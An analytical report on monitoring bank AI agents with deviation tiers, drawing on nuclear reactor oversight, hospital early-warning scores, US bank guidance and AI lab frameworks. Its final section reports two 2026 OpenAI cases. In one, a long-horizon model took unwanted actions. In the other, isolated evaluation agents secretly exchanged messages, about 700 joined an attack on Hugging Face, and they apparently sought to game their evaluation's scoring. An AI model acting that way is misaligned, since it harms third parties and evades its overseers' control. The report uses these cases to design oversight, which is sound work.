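The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, after criticism that its previous assessments were subjective and inconsistent. Plants report indicators every quarter, such as unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators and four colours. Green means expected performance, and white means performance outside the normal range, although the plant still meets its safety objectives. Yellow means a minimal reduction in the safety margin, and red means a significant one. Inspectors give the same colours to the problems they find.

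The Action Matrix then determines the response from the colours from both sources. This is a simplified version of the rules in the NRC inspection manual.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites in the same broad area | The plant finds the cause, and the NRC inspects its analysis |
| 3 | One yellow, or three whites in the same area | A wider inspection to see how far the problem extends |
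| 4 | One red, several yellows, or column 3 problems that persist or spread | The most extensive inspection, written commitments and possibly an order to shut down |
| 5 | The NRC judges the plant's performance unacceptable | A shutdown order |

Under this scheme, good readings can't cancel out a bad one, as they can in an average. A single red reading puts a plant in column 4 but doesn't automatically shut it down. Shutdown is only one option in column 4, and column 5 requires the NRC to decide that it no longer has reasonable assurance of safe operation.

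The rule for leaving a column would work well for agents. If an indicator turns white and returns to green the next quarter, the plant still stays in the higher column until it passes the follow-up inspection. A plant that passes can move down even if the indicator is still white. Likewise, an amber indicator should start the response for the refund agent, and only passing the review should end it.

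Quarterly reporting would work much less well for an AI agent than for a nuclear plant. Plants send in their data about 21 days after each quarter ends, so a problem on 1 January might not show up in the indicators until 21 April. The NRC can accept this delay because it also has at least two inspectors based at every site.

### Why the nuclear indicators are nearly always green

Critics object that an indicator that is almost always green gives little warning. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005, about 0.5%, were outside the acceptable category. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a campaign group's report, gives an average Action Matrix column of 1.22 across all reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. Only Fort Calhoun averaged above 2.

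The 0.5% figure understates how often the indicators flagged a plant, because each plant reports many of them. The 103 plants had 2,060 plant-quarters in those five years. If no two of the 156 readings came from the same plant in the same quarter, 7.6% of plant-quarters had one. Inspection findings added more flags, and 79 of the 103 plants received extra oversight at some point.

A more damaging criticism is that the indicators missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that it had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in. The NRC's inspectors had missed it too. According to a statement at a U.S. Congress hearing, they had given the plant green findings in every area until then. None of the public indicators on the NRC's current list measures corrosion directly, although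 one tracks leaks of reactor coolant.

The GAO concluded that the process was weak at spotting early signs of decline. It wanted more attention to safety culture, meaning habits such as following procedures and fixing small faults promptly. The NRC generally agreed and added safety culture checks, although some in the industry complained that the checks were too subjective.

The NRC attributes the abundance of green indicators to plants becoming safer. Its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. It also reports that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, and that accident precursors (events or equipment failures that raise the risk of a serious accident) have fallen by about 60%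 over 25 years. The drop in precursors is better evidence than the drop in shutdowns, because shutdowns are themselves one of the indicators.

This is a reasonable defence of the green readings, but it doesn't show that the indicators would catch another case like Davis-Besse. The staff also report that every indicator worse than green in the past ten years involved a plant transient (a disturbance in operation, such as a sudden shutdown), so the other indicators stayed green at every plant for a decade. There may have been no problems to detect, but this record can't show whether their thresholds are set correctly.

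The NRC staff had planned to rewrite the indicators and then drop any inspections the new ones made unnecessary. They gave up the rewrite after plant operators argued that the agency already had the data it needed. In March 2026 the Commission still approved changes that, together with other measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, told KQ2, a regional news site, that a reduction isn't bad in itself but that the agency has to evaluate whether it did the right thing.

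The NRC based its decision on more than green indicators. Still, a bank should be wary of using a long run of green indicators to justify fewer audits of its agent, because audits are how it would find a fault that no indicator measures.

### Hospital scores and the medical emergency teams

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) combines vital signs that nurses already measured into one number. Britain's Royal College of Physicians published it in 2012 and revised it in 2017. Breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature each get 0 to 3 points, with more points for more abnormal readings. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the maximum is 20.

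| Score | How often to check the patient | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient |
| 3 for any one sign | At least hourly | The ward's doctors review the patient |
| 5 or 6 | At least hourly | Urgent review by staff trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

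Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has slightly abnormal oxygen, temperature, blood pressure and pulse (1 point each). No sign is alarming by itself, but the total of 6 triggers an urgent review. A patient whose only abnormal sign is a systolic blood pressure of 88 has a total of 3, but all 3 points come from one sign, which triggers the override and brings in a doctor. Because NEWS is a sum, normal signs don't lower the score as they would in an average.

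The score is good at identifying patients who are about to die. In 2013, Smith and colleagues tested it on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 acute medical admissions. Its AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.894. It was less accurate at predicting unplanned admissions to intensive care (0.857) and much less accurate at predicting cardiac arrest (0.722).

Smith and colleagues used the same data that researchers had used to build a close forerunner of NEWS, so the result may somewhat overstate the accuracy of NEWS. Deaths are also easy to predict, since some patients who die in hospital are already near the end of their lives and no emergency team could save them. An alarm could therefore have a high AUROC for death and still help very few people.

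The MERIT trial, published by Hillman and colleagues in 2005, tested the response instead. It randomised 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve introduced a medical emergency team that staff could call before a patient's heart stopped, and eleven carried on as before. Staff could call the team for any single danger sign, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, or if they were seriously worried about a patient. After four months of preparation, the researchers compared the hospitals for six months.

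| Per 1,000 admissions | With emergency teams | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions combined | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Unexpected deaths alone | 1.06 | 1.18 |

In MERIT, calls nearly tripled, but the combined rate of bad outcomes was only 9% lower (p = 0.64), which could easily be due to chance. MERIT came before NEWS and used different triggers, so it isn't a test of NEWS. It does show that a hospital can respond much more often without clearly benefiting patients.

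One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. Among patients in the team hospitals who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, only 30% had a visit from the team. The trial may also have been too small, since it compared 23 hospitals and their results varied. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) later pooled studies of such teams and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests, along with lower hospital mortality. But many of those studies only compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in hospitals with and without teams, so a before-and-after comparison might have credited the teams with an improvement that also happened without them.

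### What carries over to AI agents

Several of these rules would apply to AI agents with little change. Under the current Basel rules, a day counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate its loss or its risk estimate. A gap in the refund agent's log should likewise count against it, because otherwise a broken monitor would keep the agent in the green tier. The response can also grow within a tier, as the capital charge does. The bank might cut the agent's refund limit from $200 to $100 after five errors in 250, and to $50 after seven. Supervisors can also withdraw a trading desk's model without closing the desk, because the desk can fall back on the standard method. A simple refund program, approved in advance, would let the bank withdraw the agent without stopping refunds.

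The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) also calls for more frequent checks as the score rises. Software can do this easily, and with a statistical indicator the bank then collects evidence fastest when it most needs it.

Operators of AI agents can partly avoid the problem in MERIT, where staff often failed to call the emergency team. On a red reading, software can remove a payment tool without waiting for anyone to decide, but an amber reading still depends on a busy person. If reviewers opened only 30% of amber cases, as the emergency teams reached only 30% of those patients, good detection would achieve little.

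Speed is the most obvious difference. Hourly checks are intensive monitoring for a patient, but the refund agent could make 1,800 payments between checks, so it also needs a pre-execution gate.

A bigger obstacle to copying NEWS is that AI agents have no common normal range. A breathing rate of 25 a minute is worrying in almost any adult, so one scale can serve a whole country and researchers can test it on tens of thousands of patients. A refund share of 32% might be alarming for one agent and routine for another. An agent's normal range can also change overnight when a provider replaces the model, whereas human bodies don't change like that and the reactors in the NRC's fleet have kept the same basic designs for decades.

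Agents also have few recorded failures. Hospitals can test a score against the deaths and cardiac arrests they regularly record, and the NRC has a 25-year record of accident precursors, but a bank with a new agent may have no confirmed incidents. The Basel approach is the most useful here because it needs no examples of failure, only an agreed error rate and a way to count errors. The bank can use it to estimate how often a sound agent would turn amber, but not how much money an amber response saves.

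To find that out, the bank would need a randomised trial of the amber response, and the number of agents in it could overstate the strength of the evidence. MERIT had many thousands of patients but only 23 hospitals, and patients in the same hospital share its staff and practices. Forty agents running on the same provider's model similarly share faults, so a trial of them might provide little more information than a trial of two or three independent agents.

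## What do supervisors, banks and AI laboratories do now?

US bank supervisors leave each bank to decide how to monitor its AI agents. In April 2026 they issued new guidance on models that excludes agents, and in November one of them published a framework for bank examiners that covers agents but creates no requirements. AI laboratories publish their own thresholds, but these mostly concern what a model can do. When OpenAI's systems misbehaved in 2026, the company restricted them much as a red tier would require, though in one case about a week passed before it traced an attack to its own agents.

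### The new guidance on models leaves agents out

For 15 years, the main US text on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. It described how banks should develop, test and monitor quantitative models, such as credit scorecards. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2. Two other supervisors issued the same guidance: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

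The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions agents only in a footnote. It calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and places both outside its scope. It adds that a bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. The fictional bank therefore still needs controls on its refund agent, but it has to decide for itself what they should be. American Banker, a trade newspaper, complained that the agencies that issued the guidance had left bankers to sort out many of their concerns about agents.

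The new text is also looser than the old one for the models it does cover.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only a complex method of this kind; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind them don't count |
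| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Size of bank | No general cut-off | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. Losing the yearly review matters little for agents, because a provider can replace a model at any time.

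SR 26-2 isn't enforceable either. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, a broad category in US banking law.

Some of the guidance is still useful for agents. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe how banks set their own performance thresholds and consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model that keeps missing them. None of these repairs stops the model immediately. That makes sense for a model that estimates next year's loan losses, because people can correct the estimate before anyone acts on it. The refund agent acts on its own conclusions, so the bank has to limit the agent's payments before repairing it.

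The agencies also accept that a bank may need a model before finishing its validation. In that case, they suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The refund bank could do the same after an unexpected model update by cutting automatic refunds to $50 while it reruns its tests. This would be less strict than Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule, which suspends an agent as soon as the software detects a new model version.

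In SR 26-2, the agencies use "inherent risk" for weaknesses that come from a model's assumptions, complexity and data. They count the harm a model could do under its "exposure" (how much business depends on it) and its "purpose", which together make up its "materiality". A simple program that sends large payments would therefore have low inherent risk but high materiality. An inherent risk class for agents is meant to rate potential harm, so a bank that copies the SR 26-2 wording into its agent policy could end up rating the model's weaknesses instead.

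### The monitor may be a model even if the agent isn't

The agencies exclude agents from their guidance, but say its principles still apply to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Suppose the refund agent checks a fraud score from a traditional statistical model before it pays. The bank would have official guidance for the model that produces the score, but not for the agent that decides what to do with it.

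It is harder to say whether the software that monitors the agent is a model under the new definition. A hash comparison isn't, because it follows a fixed rule and involves no statistical theory. A Population Stability Index for three tools is a sum of three terms, which is close to the simple arithmetic that the agencies exclude. But the measure of drift in reasoning uses an embedding model, an average over hundreds of texts and a threshold from a bootstrap, so it looks a lot like a complex statistical method that turns data into an estimate.

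If an examiner agreed, the bank might have to list, document and validate its drift monitor more thoroughly than the agent itself. This could push banks towards hash checks, which need less paperwork but can't detect a change in behaviour. The thresholds in a drift monitor do need independent checking, though, and SR 26-2 has a good description of who should do it. It calls this "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The refund agent's owner would not be independent enough.

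The agencies' advice on products from outside vendors also fits agents well, though it doesn't formally apply to them. The agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still want the bank to monitor whether the results are accurate and the product remains fit for its purpose. The refund bank would therefore check a sample of refunds against the courier's records, even if it knew nothing about how the provider trained the model.

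The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The FDIC has since asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology. The request cites agentic AI as one source of new threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from a properly controlled experiment. A written approved state would help a bank answer that, because it records what the experiment was supposed to include and when it was supposed to stop.

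### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further on November 4, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduces a framework for examining banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and here it covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already deals with other models.

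The framework has sixteen components, several of which resemble parts of a deviation tier scheme. The table draws on a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Part of the tier scheme | What the OCC suggests a bank may do |
| --- | --- |
| Approved state | Record what the agent should and shouldn't do, who may use it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it |
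| Inherent risk class | Rate each use before it starts and after any material change |
| Indicators and thresholds | Fit the metrics, thresholds and escalation to the consequences of failure, the agent's autonomy, its expected variability and how fast it changes |
| Human approval | Choose between approval before each action and active monitoring by someone able to intervene |
| Containment | Write down and test how the bank would detect a failure, contain or suspend the agent, and keep the service running |

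The record of permitted use is close to the approved state, and it also lists what the agent is not for, which the refund agent's record left out. If the refund agent started answering questions about mortgages, no existing rule about refunds would cover this, but a sentence saying that the agent handles only refunds would make it a clear deviation.

"Expected variability" is the closest the summary comes to the idea of a baseline, although the OCC doesn't supply a number for any threshold.

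The Morrison Foerster summary also says that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Suppose one refund email in 10,000 contains another customer's records. An agent that sends 43,200 emails a day (30 a minute) would send about four of these a day, but a reviewer who read 300 random emails would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. To catch them, the bank would need a rule that compares the records in every email with the customer's account before the email goes out.

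Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when updates, prompts or outside suppliers change a system's behaviour. The OCC wants examiners to consider whether the people overseeing an agent have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. A reviewer who approves 300 refunds an hour would probably not meet that standard.

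The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a sequence for handling mistakes that have already reached customers. The bank identifies everyone affected, works out each person's loss, and has someone independent check that it has put things right. The refund bank should do this before it reinstates an agent. If the agent wrongly refused refunds for three days, the customers it turned away are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the payment system.

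### Where the refund agent would fall

The framework also includes four illustrative tiers, which classify systems by inherent risk and don't measure whether an agent has changed. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money.

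The published examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and unprompted messages from an agent to customers in Tier 2. The refund agent emails customers, so it would probably be at least in Tier 2. Its payments could put it in Tier 1, depending on whether the bank counts single refunds or their total. A single refund of up to $200 is small, but 30 refunds a minute averaging $150 would total about $6.5 million in a day.

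Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula rates the same agent differently, giving it 16.2 out of 38, barely enough for their middle class. The gap is wider for an agent that can only look up orders and email customers. With an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 4, it would score 9.4 and fall in their lowest class, while the OCC's example would put it in the second highest of four. A bank that used their formula to set its controls could therefore surprise an examiner who had the OCC's examples in mind.

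The OCC neither requires a scoring method nor assigns fixed controls to each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. This gives banks room for judgement, but two banks could reasonably put identical agents in different tiers.

The OCC rates systems by their consequences, human oversight and "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank hands over. It deliberately doesn't rate them by how advanced they are. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This is sensible, and it matters for the simple refund program the bank might keep as a substitute for its agent. SR 26-2 would exclude that program because it only follows rules, but under the OCC's approach it would still need a risk rating because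 it can send money.

The framework is weaker on faults that many agents share. SR 26-2 describes it as sound practice to assess risk across models as a group, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. In the new framework, the OCC says it isn't implying any requirement to add up AI risk across a bank. Yet shared faults are probably a bigger problem for agents, since many may run on the same provider's model. The OCC does list interdependencies among the factors for rating a use, and concentrations among the things managers may want to see in reports. A bank could meet both suggestions by counting how many agents each provider could change at once.

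### Rules, guidance and outside comments

The OCC's framework is written for examiners, and none of it binds banks. Steptoe notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But examiners may use it to decide what to ask, so banks have a practical reason to read it.

Existing law applies to agents. According to The Legal 500, the OCC says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations and warns that an agent could mislead customers by inventing a fee or an interest rate. A lender that refuses someone credit must also be able to give the reasons, whether a person or an agent made the decision. These laws set a standard for the outcome and leave the bank to choose indicators that warn it before an agent falls short.

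Incident reporting is one of the few areas with a binding numerical requirement. A rule that US bank supervisors adopted in 2021 gives a bank 36 hours to notify its supervisor of a serious computer-security incident, starting when the bank determines that one has occurred. A bank that takes two months to discover an incident could therefore still report it on time. A red tier with a short delay would help banks discover incidents sooner, although most red readings wouldn't be serious enough to report.

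Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing advice specifically for agents. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government's media and technology agency published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's powers before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. It also advises organisations to define when a person must approve an action, for example when it is irreversible or unusual. An unusual action is a deviation, so this advice goes beyond rating inherent risk.

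The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under these, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Like the OCC's tiers, those ratings describe how much could go wrong. The proposal also covers monitoring and change management once a system is in use.

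In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a report on monitoring AI adoption. The report concerns indicators for the whole financial system, such as how heavily banks depend on the same few suppliers. A central bank could use such an indicator to see that one faulty model update would disrupt many banks at once, but it wouldn't help a single bank decide whether to suspend its refund agent.

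| Source | Status | Use for deviation tiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection and lending laws | Binding | Set the outcomes that an agent must not breach |
| US incident notification rule | Binding | Sets a deadline after the bank identifies a serious incident |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes agents | May cover the monitor or a model the agent consults |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners | Suggests what to record, monitor and test |
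| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Recommends monitoring and human approval of unusual actions |
| Doyle-Spare's paper on the BIS website | An outsider's comment | Proposes a measure of how an agent uses terms |

The table includes the last row because the paper is on the BIS website and could be mistaken for official guidance. Law-firm summaries also need care because they describe Tier 1 differently. Jones Day says it covers autonomous systems that could affect customers or finances, while National Law Review says it covers those with a high effect. Almost any agent that emails customers meets the first description, but far fewer meet the second.

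### What banks have in place

Banks' handling of their agents is harder to find out about than supervisors' expectations. The best public clues come from the questions supervisors ask. In October 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC had been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether they can trace an agent's decisions afterwards, and how they would shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment.

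The refund bank's answers to those questions would cover most of the tier scheme. It could answer the question about limits with its record of permissions, and the one about tracing decisions with its logs. If it ran a shutdown drill, it could report a measured shutdown time instead of a promise. But the reported questions are about whether a bank can control its agents, and a bank could answer all of them well without measuring whether an agent's behaviour has drifted.

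According to the same report, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. For a bank that relies on agents, recovery includes being able to work without them. If the refund agent normally handles 43,200 refunds a day and a person takes two minutes over each one, replacing it would take 1,440 hours of work a day, or 180 people on eight-hour shifts. A simple approved program that could handle three-quarters of the cases would reduce that to 45 people. The bank should know these figures before it sets a red threshold, because it would need that many people whenever it suspended the agent.

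The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed AI practices at a group of banks in 2024, and its findings are somewhat better evidence than unnamed sources. It found banks rating their AI by impact, complexity and reliance, the same three factors it later put in its proposed guidelines. Banks therefore already use inherent risk classes, at least in Singapore. The review came before most banks had agents that could act on their own, and it doesn't show that green, amber and red deviation tiers work on agents.

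Consultants and advisers tend to be more confident. Charles River Associates (2026) argues that a bank with a durable system for rating its AI by materiality will be able to deploy AI faster than banks that treat model risk mainly as a compliance exercise. That's plausible, since staff with clear rules spend less time arguing about each new agent. But the claim is a prediction, and the firm sells advice on this subject. In the Reuters report, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton said that banks often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place. His firm also has a commercial interest in that view, although judging by their questions, the supervisors seem to have a similar worry.

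Vendor surveys deserve even less weight. A survey might find that 80% of banks "monitor their agents", but this could mean anything from a daily glance at a dashboard to a gate that checks every payment. It would be more useful to ask a bank when it last had an amber reading, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. If a bank has never had an amber reading, this could mean that its agents are very stable or that it measures very little about them.

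Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. According to American Banker, a report by the insurance firm Gallagher Re and MIT found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The increase is so large partly because generative AI was barely in use in 2021. The coverage gaps matter more to the refund bank, which may have to bear the entire loss from a missed deviation.

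### Why capability thresholds are a different instrument

AI laboratories also publish thresholds that trigger set responses, but these are based on a model's capabilities rather than its deviation from an approved state. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published policies with a similar logic.

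| | Capability threshold | Deviation tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What could this model do? | Has this agent left its approved state? |
| Subject | A model, in all its possible uses | One agent, with its own prompt, tools and permissions |
| Comparison | A fixed level of dangerous ability | The agent's own record and baseline |
| Timing | Mostly before release, then at intervals | Throughout the agent's working life |
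| Usual response | Stronger security or a restricted release | Review or containment of the agent |

The methods also differ. People who test for dangerous capabilities try to get the best performance they can out of a model to find its limits, whereas a deviation monitor observes ordinary work. The refund agent could run on a model capable of writing sophisticated malware and still be green, as long as it only handled refunds. An agent on a much weaker model could be red because somebody had deleted half of its instructions.

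Capability still matters for the inherent risk class, but neither the OCC's tiers nor Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula gives it much weight. Both start from what an agent has permission to do, which works well if the agent can't exceed its permissions. As long as the payment system enforces a $200 limit, for example, a refund agent can't pay a customer more than that, however capable it is. But a more capable model might find a way around a limit that its predecessor never tested. The bank should therefore recheck the agent's permissions as well as the thresholds whenever a provider upgrades the model, particularly if the agent can write code or reach the open internet.

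Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, proposed a framework in 2025 that comes closer to deviation tiers. It combines key risk indicators with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards are working. A developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then sets thresholds for the two kinds of indicator in pairs. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must have reached its own to keep the overall risk within the tolerance. For example, once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking ability, the developer would need to have reached a certain standard of security around the model.

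The framework is for companies that develop the most advanced models, and many of its risk indicators measure capability. The pairing would also be useful for agents. The bank learns little about how much trouble it is in from a refund share of 32% unless it also knows how quickly it can stop the payments.

The bank could work out the control threshold from its tolerance. Suppose it is willing to lose at most $5,000 to any one fault, and that a fault would make 20% of refunds wrongful. At 30 refunds a minute averaging $150, the bank would lose $900 a minute, so the payment tool would have to stop within about five and a half minutes of the fault starting. If every refund were wrongful, the limit would be just over one minute.

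| Part of the delay | If checks run hourly | If checks run every two minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait for the next check | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to block the payment tool | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average wrongful refunds before the block | $28,800 | $2,700 |

The hourly schedule would miss the target even if the bank blocked the tool instantly after each reading. The two-minute schedule would meet it on average, but only for a fault large enough to show up in a single reading. If refunds make up a fifth of its calls, the agent would make about 300 calls in two minutes. That's enough to spot a jump in the refund share from 20% to 32%, but a rise to 22% would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. To handle the smaller rise, the bank would need a method that combines readings over time or a gate that checks each payment.

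The weak point is estimating risk from the indicators. The $5,000 limit assumes that a fault makes 20% of refunds wrongful, and a bank with no recorded faults would have to guess that percentage. A laboratory has a harder task, because it must estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a score on a hacking test. Still, an organisation that sets limits this way has to write down its guesses, and it can then improve them as incidents and drills provide evidence.

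### Two cases at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a case in which the deviation came from a new kind of model, one trained to work on a single task for a long time. The company gave some staff access to the model. Its persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During this limited use, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access.

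Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and let users see and control more of what it was doing. It also began monitoring "trajectories", the full sequences of steps that a model takes in a task.

This resembles the reinstatement process for a red agent, because the company investigated the cause, added a test and restored some powers. The trajectory monitoring is probably the most relevant change for a bank, since it could catch split payments that checks on single actions miss. The account is the company's own, and longer use would be needed to show whether the fixes worked.

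OpenAI concludes from the case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. For the refund bank, this means that the first weeks after approval need the tightest amber thresholds, even though the agent has just passed every test.

The other case was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had likely carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

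METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

A deviation tier could have helped here. The approved number of messages between isolated agents is zero, so the first message would have been enough to trigger red. This requires someone to define the indicator beforehand and a monitor that can see the channel the agents use. A bank that runs several agents could start by listing which agents may communicate and treating any other contact as a breach.

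In its August post on the incident, OpenAI wrote that safeguards need to work as fast as the agents do, and that it would slow the growth of its models' capabilities if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Containment therefore extended beyond the agents involved to the development of later models, which may share the same faults.

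Nine days would be far too long for an agent that handles money. If the refund agent ran at 30 refunds a minute for that long, it would pay out about $58 million before anyone noticed. A bank can shorten the delay by including customers and suppliers in its monitoring. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a customer who receives someone else's refund may likewise notice the error before the bank does. The complaint should include the time of the payment and go straight to the people who can suspend the agent, so that they can check the agent's log for that minute.
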